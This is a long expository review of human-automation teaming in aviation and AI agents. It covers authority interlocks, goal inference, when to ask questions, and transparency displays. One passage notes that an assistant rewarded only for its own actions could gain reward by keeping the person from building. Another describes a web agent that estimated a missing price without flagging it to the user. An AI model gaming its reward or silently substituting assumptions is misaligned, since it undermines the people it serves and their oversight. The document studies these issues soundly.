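Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may see some machines as tools and others as teammates. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger selects a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman, because success would depend on whether the drone understood the threats and would help when needed. On this view, whether a machine is a tool or a teammate depends on how much its work and the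 person's work depend on each other, and a single product could be both. The diversion software, for example, is a tool when it calculates fuel and something closer to a teammate when it warns that the hospital has closed.

The two camps are closer in practice than their language suggests. Shively and colleagues keep the pilot in command and ultimately responsible for the team's performance. The winning robot team gave its operator both extensive automation and control over each step, as Shneiderman recommends.

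European regulators have combined the vocabulary of teamwork with human accountability. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, sorts AI applications into three main levels:

- At Level 1 the system assists, and people make the decisions and carry them out.
- Level 2 is called "human-AI teaming". The system can make and carry out some decisions, but the user oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. In the "cooperation" half of this level the system helps users reach their own goal, and in the "collaboration" half it works with them on a shared one.
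- At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or not involved at all.

EASA says Level 3 will need separate thinking about who is accountable. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August extends to that level. So calling humans and automation a "team" need not make responsibility unclear if the rules specify who is accountable for what. However, rules can't guarantee that the user has enough time and information to use the override.

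Whether designers treat the automation as a teammate or a tool affects a few design decisions, including whether it adapts to individuals. Shively and colleagues imagine a profile of each pilot's preferences that follows the pilot from station to station, while a designer who thought of the software as a tool would be more likely to make it behave the same way for everyone. The choice also affects training. With a teammate, pilots would learn how to operate it and also practise questioning it and listening to it in the crew's teamwork training.

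The most important decision is when the automation may overrule people. Shneiderman approves of interlocks, such as the one that stops pilots from using reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the aircraft is on the ground. The condition is fixed, and pilots can learn it. Shively and colleagues go further and suggest that automation might contact air traffic control, or in extreme cases take over the aircraft, if a pilot has departed significantly from the flight plan "without a plausible explanation".

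Automation can't judge whether an explanation is plausible unless it has enough information about the crew's goal. A medical diversion, for example, departs sharply from the flight plan, and the chosen airport may look like a poor choice on fuel and delay. Software that lacks the reason for the diversion could mistake the crew's best decision for a sign that something was wrong with them. The more authority a designer gives automation over people, the more of their goal it has to hold. This is a practical reason to use fixed interlocks wherever they are enough.

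### How a poor division reveals itself

A division of work is faulty if it gives automation authority to act without the information it needs. Johnson and colleagues made this mistake while preparing for the competition. They recorded the movements of a successful attempt to grasp and lift the hose, and had the robot replay them as a script. Only the operator could tell whether the robot's grip was good, but the script ran without stopping, so the operator had no chance to check.

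After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script and see each movement before it happened. But an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs in the competition, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. The operator made an average of seven corrections per run, and the team recovered from all eight scripts that failed. Since the robot and the task stayed the same across versions, comparing them gives better evidence for the method than the team's score does. The comparison also shows that letting the operator observe the automation wasn't enough without a way to redirect it.

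The opposite fault is to make people responsible for something they can't control. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to Shneiderman, the designers of MCAS believed that it could not fail. The manual didn't mention it, and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual override, but they were still responsible for the aircraft. MCAS also had authority without adequate information, because it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the air. The case is evidence against hidden automation, but it doesn't settle whether automation should be a tool or a teammate, because people should be able to see what it is doing in either role.

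Usage figures can hide a fault of this kind. The robot's operator used an on-screen virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands, so a designer might have removed the clumsier joint-by-joint controls used for the rest. Johnson and colleagues report that without those controls they would have failed three of the five hose runs. People may need an override they hardly ever use in order to be accountable for the result.

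Designers can check each task in the interdependence table for both faults before anyone flies. Whoever acts must have the relevant information, and whoever is responsible must be able to see the action in time and change it. Suppose the diversion software sent the new destination to air traffic control as soon as its ranking changed. It would be acting without news from the hospital, and the captain would be responsible for a turn she had not chosen. Requiring her approval before the message goes out would correct the second fault, but the first would remain until the software had information about which hospitals were open.

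## Conveying the goal by statement, inference or question

Once a designer has worked out which parts of the goal the automation needs, the automation still has to get that information. People can state the goal, or the automation can infer it from their actions or ask. Two pilots may use all three methods within a minute. The captain says where they are going, the first officer sees her open the list of hospitals, and he asks when something doesn't fit. Automation can now use each method to some degree, but statements leave things out, the automation can infer the wrong goal, and questions take time and attention that a crew may not have.

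### Goals in a formal language

Before language models, programmers had to write a team's goal in a formal language for a machine to reason about it. In 2017 Scheutz and colleagues published a framework for doing this in teams of people and robots. Lindley and colleagues cite it as an example of making goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicit. Each fact is a short expression, such as GOAL(captain, x), which means that the captain has the goal x. A role combines several such facts. For example, a searcher in a rescue team has the goals of searching an area and reporting the results, needs a map, must be able to open doors, and has to keep a superior informed.

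Rules let a robot draw conclusions from these facts. When a person orders a robot to go somewhere, the robot concludes that its goal is to be there and that the person wants to know whether it heard the order and when it arrives. Suppose a medic sends one robot to a triage point and tells another to follow it. If the medic asks the second robot where it is going, it can combine the two orders and name the triage point, although nobody gave it a destination. Under another rule, a robot adopts any plan that a superior orders, unless the plan conflicts with the team's common goal. In the diversion, such a rule would give the software grounds to object if the captain chose the town with only a clinic.

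Designers can inspect a formal model line by line, which is hard with a language model. But a formal model, like the planning software, covers only what someone has defined. The framework also assumes that team members are truthful, so a robot accepts whatever a teammate tells it. The framework's designers had tried parts of it on robots, but not the whole. Lindley and colleagues observe that researchers have often developed formal models in controlled settings, for specific tasks and known teams.

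Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, propose a representation called Goal Terrain. It would record the team's goals and subgoals, the dependencies between them, the people and equipment available, and the constraints, as well as the team's expectations, such as a weather forecast. The software would compare these expectations with what actually happens, estimate how any difference affects the chance of success, and offer alternatives.

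Their example is a team of one person, two ground robots and a drone, which must check a suspicious package on a road before a convoy arrives. The person must stay at a safe distance. The drone can watch for enemy fighters or look for a remote detonator, but not both. The plan is for one package. If the team finds several, the software would report the difference and suggest bringing in more help, slowing the convoy or diverting it.

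Recording expectations is useful because a plan can fail without anyone breaking a limit. If the diversion plan included "the hospital is accepting heart patients", the software could treat news of a closure as a reason to reconsider. Somebody would still have to write that expectation down, and people tend to leave out the ones that seem obvious. Carraway and colleagues have also only illustrated Goal Terrain with a rough drawing, and they leave building and testing it to later work.

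### Written instructions for AI agents

AI agents accept goals in ordinary language, so a captain can brief one as she would brief the first officer, without detailing the method. The Army exercise showed that even people who receive a statement of intent often misjudge what it implies.

Software developers often give AI agents written statements in a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which they add to the folder that holds a project's code. The file typically describes how the project is organised, which tools to use and which conventions to follow, and the agent receives it at the start of every job. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

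Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used 300 tasks from well-known projects and built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files. Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted every task without a context file and with one generated by a language model. The agents also attempted the new tasks with the developers' files. An agent succeeded if its changes to the code passed a set of tests.

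| Context file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, well-known projects | Down 0.5% | Up 20% |
| Generated, less familiar projects | Down 2% | Up 23% |
| Written by developers, less familiar projects | Up 2.4% | Up by as much as 19% |

Each of the changes in success could have been due to chance, but the developers' files did better than the generated ones by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

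The agents acted on the files, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of how a project was organised helped little, since agents took about as many steps to reach the relevant files with a description as without one. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that an agent couldn't find in the project itself, such as an unusual convention.

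These results are limited evidence about the effect of stating goals, because the researchers had a language model rewrite the new tasks as detailed specifications, which already described the result the agents had to produce. A context file could add mainly information about how to work. The tests also gave no credit for following a project's conventions, though getting agents to follow them may be the main reason a developer writes the file. The study doesn't show how a statement of purpose and priorities would affect an agent with a vague task. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where instructions left out the result or the limits, supplying the missing part made a large difference.

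Other evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which context files made Codex agents more efficient, but that study did not control how the agents received the contents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* therefore compares agents that always receive the whole file with agents that get a hint about where to look things up.

For the diversion, the evidence favours a short statement. The statement should include the captain's priority, treatment over avoiding delay, because an agent can't look that up as it can runway lengths and approach procedures.

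### Estimating a goal from behaviour

People often reveal a goal without stating it. A captain who skips three cheaper airports and selects the one beside the big hospital gives a strong hint about her goal. To use the hint, a machine needs a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each, and an estimate of how likely each action would be if the person had that goal. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's starting probability by the probability of the observed action given that goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Researchers call the resulting probabilities the machine's belief.

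Suppose the planning software considers two goals, "least delay" and "best hospital". Most diversions are about delay, so it starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A pilot then picks the hospital airport. Pilots who want the least delay would pick it 10 percent of the time, and pilots who want the best hospital would pick it 70 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Possible goal | Belief before | Probability of this choice | Product | Belief after |
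|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least delay | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.36 |
| Best hospital | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.22 = 0.64 |

One choice has made "best hospital" the likelier goal, but the software is still far from certain. The choice was seven times as likely under that goal as under the other, so it raised the odds from 1:4 to 7:4. A second, independent choice of equal strength would raise the software's belief in "best hospital" to about 0.92. If the hospital airport had also been the cheapest, the choice would have been about equally likely under both goals, and the belief would have stayed near 0.2.

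### Learning the goal while helping

A machine that learns a person's goal only by watching has to decide when to start helping. An assistance game treats watching and helping as one problem. It is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine act in the same setting and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines the reward. The machine earns a high reward only if the person's real goal is met, so it has an incentive to learn that goal. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016 under other names.

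Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the pair's aim as the largest expected value of

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, h_t is the person's action, a_t is the machine's action, θ is the goal, R is the shared reward and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The machine chooses its actions based on the history of the game because it can't observe θ.

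Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier experiments mostly used about ten or fewer. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain reward by keeping the person from building. They instead separated prediction from action. One part of the system estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to choose a move.

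With a simulated builder, the new assistant cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions. Human participants then built the same house once for practice and four times in random order: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

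Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. That one small action corrected the assistant's understanding of the goal, as a remark would between colleagues.

Minecraft suits this approach because people act constantly, each block they place gives information, and anyone can undo a mistake in a second. A diversion offers only a few choices, some of which the crew can't easily reverse. The result also depended on a good model of how people behave. Simulated builders that played almost perfectly predicted real people poorly, and the researchers did better with a model that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded.

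### Where inference goes wrong

A machine can't tell from some actions which of two goals a person has, however carefully it observes them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that this can limit how much a machine learns. In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. The person wants either shape A, which needs both blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

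Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. This is the only sensible move for A, so its probability under A is 1. Under B either move is sensible, so its probability is 1/2. If the robot's starting belief in A is b, Bayes' rule gives

belief in A = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A robot that starts with 0.3 belief in A rises only to 0.46, so it still favours B and puts its block on top. If the person had tried the top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds belief in B, the person has no move that gets shape A. Being more careful or consistent doesn't help, since the formula already assumes the person never makes a mistake.

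As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the person's moves as signals. A person who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would start on top, because only B allows that move. A block at the side is therefore evidence for A, and a robot that reasons this way becomes practically certain that the goal is A. People do something similar when they exaggerate a gesture so that a partner will notice.

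The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signalling move that carries no penalty for the person, and the supporting experiment was a simulation. Outside those conditions, the remedy could produce the wrong result, because a person who wanted B but started at the side without thinking about signals would get shape A. Other researchers have raised the more general concern that the method relies on people to signal deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot more responsive to what people do. For the diversion, teaching pilots the convention would be safer than assuming they will work it out themselves.

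A machine can also act in ways that reveal a person's goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a method for cooking tasks in which several recipes begin with the same steps. The method concentrates on critical decision points and identifies the person's recipe earlier than two existing methods do. Similarly, the diversion software could show the cheapest airport and the hospital airport side by side early on, and infer the pilot's goal from the choice.

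*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses of inference. Many methods need a complete list of possible goals in advance, and they help only once the belief has concentrated on one goal, which may leave no time to act. The need for a list is the more serious weakness in the diversion. Suppose the crew wants an airport where the passenger's family can join her, and the hospital airport happens to qualify. The software would still assign a probability of 0.64 to "best hospital", because Bayes' rule only divides the probability among the goals on the list.

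Researchers are trying to build systems that can infer a person's goal without a preset list of possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the system, which included a language model, worked out goals it had not been given in advance. The robot started with no stored skills, so in the first session each person had to steer it through the whole task.

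### When a question is worth its cost

After the pilot's choice, the software assigns a probability of 0.64 to the goal "best hospital". Suppose that diverting to the wrong airport carries a penalty of 10, and that asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the pilot's goal. If the software acts on the more likely goal, it has a 0.36 chance of being wrong, so its expected penalty is about 3.6. The software should ask, since that penalty is larger than the penalty for asking.

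The same comparison gives a general threshold. Let p be the belief in the likelier goal, L the cost of acting on the wrong one and c the cost of the question. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so asking is better when

(1 − p)L > c, or p < 1 − c/L

With these numbers the threshold is 0.9. The software should have asked the pilot even before the first choice, when it gave "least delay" a probability of 0.8 and acting on that goal had an expected loss of 2. A second choice as informative as the first would raise the probability to 0.92 and lower the expected loss to about 0.8, so the software could then stop asking.

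The threshold for acting without asking rises with the loss a mistake would cause. If the loss were 100, the software should ask unless its belief was at least 0.99, but if the loss were 2, a belief of 0.5 would be enough to act. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90 percent sure" therefore works for some decisions and not for others. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people do something similar, asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what full information would allow.

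In practice, mistakes are rarely all equally serious. Suppose landing at the town with the clinic carries a penalty of 10 if the crew wanted the hospital, but landing at the hospital carries a penalty of only 2 if they wanted to save time. With a belief of 0.64 in "best hospital", going there has an expected penalty of about 0.7, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the software can recommend the hospital without a question. With the original belief of 0.2, the hospital would still be a better choice than the town, with an expected penalty of 1.6 against 2, although "least delay" was four times as likely, but asking would have been better than either.

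Questions may also fail to settle the matter. If the software gets a wrong answer one time in ten and acts on it, the expected loss from asking is 1 for the question plus 1 for the remaining risk, still well below 3.6. In general, the value of a question is the expected result of acting on the answer minus the expected result of acting now. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model lists possible goals with a probability for each, proposes some questions and predicts the likely answers. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. The researchers tested the procedure on guessing games with low and high stakes, on online shopping with vague requests, and on choosing flights for travellers whose past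 choices only partly revealed their preferences. They compared it with rules that had the model ask whenever its confidence fell below a level tuned by hand for each task. The procedure matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning.

This supports the principle well, but someone still has to decide how much each outcome matters. In the guessing games, the researchers set the reward at 1 for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. An airline would have to decide how much harm a needless question in a busy cockpit does compared with a delayed treatment, and reasonable people would choose different figures.

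### Corrections in place of questions

Sometimes the easiest way to ask is to propose something and see whether anyone objects. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in a calculation that combines all the approaches described so far. The assistant uses a language model to suggest several things the person may have meant by their request, and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates what it would gain from asking, and what it would gain from acting and being corrected.

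When planning household tasks for simulated users, the assistant satisfied between 56 and 59 percent of their preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask for clarification asked about five times as many questions but satisfied 44 percent. One that always asked did about 6 points worse than the first assistant, so asking more questions did not mean understanding users' preferences better. In another task, where users could easily correct an answer, the calculation often showed no benefit in asking first. Ordinary language-model agents did not adapt in this way, and they generally asked less when they had more opportunity to reason.

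In the diversion, the software could put the hospital airport at the top of the list and let the pilots change it. If a correction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from proposing is about 0.4, which is less than from asking. This assumes that the pilots notice a wrong proposal. If they miss it one time in five and land at the wrong airport, the expected loss rises to about 1, the same as from asking. The software should therefore ask when the crew is tired or the list looks convincing.

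### Interruption and time pressure

A question costs more than the seconds it takes to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier research showing that the result of a task depends on when an interruption comes, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. Waiting for the answer may have a cost as well. If i is the cost of the interruption, w the cost of each minute of waiting and t the number of minutes, the software should ask when

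(1 − p)L > c + i + wt

Suppose the pilots are halfway through a checklist, so interrupting them carries a penalty of 1, and each minute of delay adds 0.5. If they can answer in a minute, the total penalty for asking is 2.5, which is still lower than the 3.6 for acting without asking. If they need four minutes, the total rises to 4, and the software should act on the information it has. An answer has no value if it arrives after the aircraft has passed the turn for the hospital.

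A designer can make questions less disruptive and delays less harmful. The software could hold the question until the pilots finish the checklist, or keep the flight on a course that suits both airports while it waits, so that even a slow answer would be worth having. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supports one or more agents working on several tasks. An agent can search for missing information itself, which leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and it can keep working after it asks. Each failed search makes the next somewhat less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask. The diversion software could look up whether a hospital is open, but it could not find out by searching how the captain weighs treatment against delay.

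The calculation's main weakness is that it relies on the machine's own belief. If the software wrongly assigns a probability of 0.99 to "least delay", it estimates an expected loss of 0.1 from acting and never asks. The same happens if the crew's real goal is missing from its list. This may partly explain why current agents so seldom ask about limits that their instructions left out. Lowering the threshold makes an agent ask more about doubts it already has, but it still won't ask about possibilities it has never represented.

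### Choosing and combining the three

The right way to convey a goal depends on what people can say in advance, how much their actions reveal, how serious a mistake would be, and whether anyone can answer questions in time.

| Conditions | What to do | In the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake would be too many | State it beforehand | Fuel reserve, runway and weather limits |
| People act often, their actions differ from goal to goal, and mistakes are easy to undo | Infer it | Which airports to show first |
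| More than one goal is plausible, a mistake is costly, and someone can answer in time | Ask | Whether treatment comes before delay |
| As above, but nobody can answer in time | Take the option that does least harm if it is wrong, and report the assumption | Head for the hospital airport and tell the crew why |

Limits should be stated, because behaviour gives little evidence of them. If pilots always land with plenty of fuel, an observer can't tell how much they would regard as too little. Priorities are harder to state completely, since people often discover them only when two things they want conflict. A machine can estimate priorities from people's choices and ask when the choices are ambiguous. The purpose can usually be stated in one sentence, while inferring it might take many observations.

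Designers have combined these methods for at least twenty years. *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems* (DeKoven and Murphy, 2006) described software to help one soldier control several uncrewed vehicles. The soldier would state goals and preferences and negotiate the plan with the software. The software would also compare the soldier's on-screen actions with a prepared model of the task to estimate what the soldier was trying to do, and request input at suitable moments. Language models allow more of this in ordinary speech, without a model of every task.

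Each method can also be used to check the others. If the captain says at the outset that treatment comes first, the software might raise its belief in "best hospital" from 0.2 to 0.95 and would have no reason to ask. Suppose she then selects the town with only a clinic, which pilots who want the best hospital would do 10 percent of the time and pilots who want the least delay would do 60 percent of the time. The belief in "best hospital" falls to 0.76, and acting on it has an expected cost of 2.4, again more than the cost of asking. The captain may have misread the list, or the doctor may have told her something that the software has no record of. The software can't tell which from her choice, so it should ask her whether the passenger still needs a cardiac unit.

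## Showing people what the automation is pursuing

People also need to know what the automation's goal is, whether or not it is the right one. If the pilots in the diversion can see that the software ranks airports by fuel and delay, they can change the ranking or ignore it. Otherwise they may mistake the list for advice about the passenger.

### Seeing and steering

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say designers should build in two properties from the start. Observability is how well people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and directability is how easily they can redirect it. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many human-machine teams perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that communicate little.

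These properties can partly make up for a lack of shared understanding because they let people correct the automation's goals themselves. The software doesn't have to represent a heart attack if the pilots can see its criteria and replace "least fuel and delay" with "shortest time to a cardiac unit". But people need both properties. The captain at Nagoya could read the mode on the display but couldn't get the aircraft out of it.

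This kind of repair depends on people noticing the mismatch in time. A first officer who hears that the hospital has closed will tell the captain even if she is looking out of the window. If software merely displays its goal, the captain has to look at the screen and make the connection herself. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that showing more of an automated system's workings helps only once someone is paying attention to the system. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or away from the centre of their vision.

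Automation that accepts a goal instead of detailed commands could make this worse. It reduces people's workload, but the National Academies warn that it may also leave them less aware of the situation, and so less likely to notice when they should step in. An AI agent that interprets the captain's request perfectly may therefore need a better display than the old planning software did.

### Six things to display

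*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives US nuclear regulators principles, derived from earlier research, for judging whether a control room keeps its operators informed about automation. Operators should be able to follow the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, and know who is responsible for what. They should be able to see the overall status at a glance and find more detail when they want it. The automation should also send a message when it meets an obstacle or needs information that only people have, and it should grade its messages by importance to keep them from becoming intrusive.

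*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, turns similar research into requirements that engineers can copy into a specification. Some require the automation to show people which information it left out of its solution, which assumptions it made and when it last updated its data. Others require it to give reasons and predictions. For example, an automatic telescope that closes its dome should tell the astronomer that the wind is high and likely to stay high.

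The two documents support six items for a display. The table shows what the crew might see during the diversion, with invented figures.

| Item | What the crew sees |
|---|---|
| Current goal | Shortest time to a cardiac unit, then least delay, then least fuel |
| Reason | Suspected heart attack, reported by the doctor at 14:10 |
| Progress | Landing in 31 minutes, hospital 12 minutes later |
| Difficulty | No word since 13:50 on whether the hospital is taking heart patients |
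| Next step | Small left turn in 3 minutes to avoid cloud; will ask before changing airport |
| Nearness to limits | 600 kg of fuel above the reserve at landing, falling by 20 kg a minute |

The reason has a time beside it so that a captain who has since heard "panic attack" can see that the software is using outdated information. The difficulty may be the most useful item, because it shows the crew what to find out by radio. Without it, the progress figures would look the same whether the hospital was open or closed.

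NASA has built a diversion display with some of these features. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a simulation in which four airline dispatchers and two pilots diverted aircraft from a ground station using a program called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. When they selected "Medical Emergency", the program gave extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. It then listed the airports with the figures behind each score, in units such as nautical miles.

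In one example, the program ranked Cheyenne first because a trauma centre was three miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway. An operator who thought landing soon was more important could change the weights and rerun the ranking. The weights therefore provided both observability and directability.

All six participants preferred this version to one without the weights and other additions. They were also more confident in the diversions they chose (7.8 versus 6.3 on a nine-point scale). Most of the other differences between the versions, including how acceptable they found the program's recommendations, could have been due to chance. The ratings show that experienced people wanted the information, but better decisions would be stronger evidence that it helped.

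### What transparency does for performance

Researchers call the disclosure of a machine's goals, reasoning and expectations "transparency". Many of their experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It has three levels:

1. What the automation is trying to do, including its goal and proposed actions.
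2. Why it is doing that.
3. What will probably happen next, and how uncertain this is.

A display doesn't always need all three. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues point out in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that someone in a hurry may need only the first and third, and that reading the reasons could cause a harmful delay. The six items cover the same information but add progress, difficulty and nearness to limits, which matter more during a long job than in a single decision.

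*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) shows both the benefits of transparency and an important limit. In the experiment, 193 participants, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A program recommended one vehicle based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. The program's information was accurate in 65 percent of missions for half of the participants and in 90 percent for the other half.

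Everyone could see how the program had scored the vehicles. Half of each group could also see how it had adjusted the scores for hazards such as thunderstorms. Everyone had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the program's information was accurate.

| Measure | Scores only | Scores and adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good advice and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
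| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rejected bad advice | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Trust in the program | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The extra information helped most when the program was less reliable. Among people who saw only the scores, those with the less reliable program made less use of its good advice than those with the more reliable one. People who could see the adjustments used good advice about equally well with either program. The adjustments probably let them judge each recommendation individually.

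But among people who could see the adjustments, those with the less reliable program rejected 76 percent of its bad advice, while those with the more reliable one rejected only 65 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked less carefully when the program was usually right. If so, a good display would be least effective when a usually reliable program makes one of its rare mistakes.

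Other experiments have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of them. Nine measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased workload. Performance usually improved, although people responded faster in some experiments and more slowly in others. Twelve of the 17 tested people who weren't experts in the task.

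Three experiments in the review, by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, suggest that the content and position of the information matter. In the first two, information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled and elsewhere, and operators reported a lower workload. Telling operators why equipment had failed improved their awareness of the situation, but telling them which equipment had failed did not.

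In the third experiment, automation ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays listed its past and current activities. Operators with these displays were no more aware of the situation than operators without them. They also checked less information and detected fewer problems in the plant. The displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. But the automation also differed from that in the first two experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect of the displays.

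### Explanations that make people too confident

An explanation can raise people's trust in automation without helping them predict what it will do. Sadler and colleagues tested 12 airline pilots with the same NASA diversion planner. Each pilot worked through six scenarios, each with six aircraft to land. The planner showed a recommended airport and basic facts about it, either alone, with the chance of landing at the first attempt, or with both that chance and the reasons for the estimate.

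The pilots trusted the planner more and followed its recommendations more often when it gave more explanation. They were also less likely to check the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation. Sadler and colleagues count this as a benefit, since checking takes time. But in their scenarios, the recommended airport was always the best one by the planner's own calculation, so the study can't show whether pilots who trusted a good explanation would still have caught a bad recommendation.

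The study also didn't measure whether the pilots could predict what the planner would do in another situation. A captain needs to know whether the planner will propose a different airport if the hospital closes, and she could find its explanations convincing without knowing this. The same caution applies to *CogInstrument* (2026), in which people planned with a language model through a tool that let them inspect and change the structure of its reasoning. Their median rating for trust in that reasoning was 5.5, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary version, though they also found the tool more mentally demanding. Being able to change the reasoning makes the model more directable, but a trust rating doesn't measure whether people predicted the model's behaviour any better.

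Explaining mistakes seems more useful. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) describes a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which some people learned why a decision aid made errors. Their trust matched the aid's abilities more closely than the trust of people who got no explanation, who sometimes distrusted a reliable aid. The explanation presumably taught those who received it when to expect an error.

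### Following the work of an AI agent

AI agents can produce more explanation than people have time to read. Their interfaces usually show a trace, which lists the agent's steps with its comments and sometimes screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies to test whether such traces help people catch mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, who worked with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent.

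In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The trace included this information, but many participants found it long and repetitive.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. The figures are for tasks in which the agent's answer was wrong.

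| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| A written answer with links to the evidence | 52% |
| A checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% |

The tasks differed between the summaries, so some of the gap may reflect how difficult the tasks were. The participants' reasons are more informative than the gap. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked logical or that they would have done much the same, but a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price. The list of assumptions drew participants' attention to choices they hadn't known the agent was making, and several singled it out for praise.

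The third study tested an improved version of the checklist. Participants found errors faster than with the original trace, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern resembles the NASA result. A clearer display can save people effort and also make them more confident when they are wrong.

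Adding more detail is unlikely to solve this. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites evidence that long reasoning traces can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they have done. According to *From Review to Reuse* (2026), software developers monitor a coding agent little while it works and mostly review the results afterwards. That is reasonable for code that nobody has used yet, but a flight crew can't wait until after landing to review the choice of airport. The display has to draw their attention to the important assumptions during the flight.

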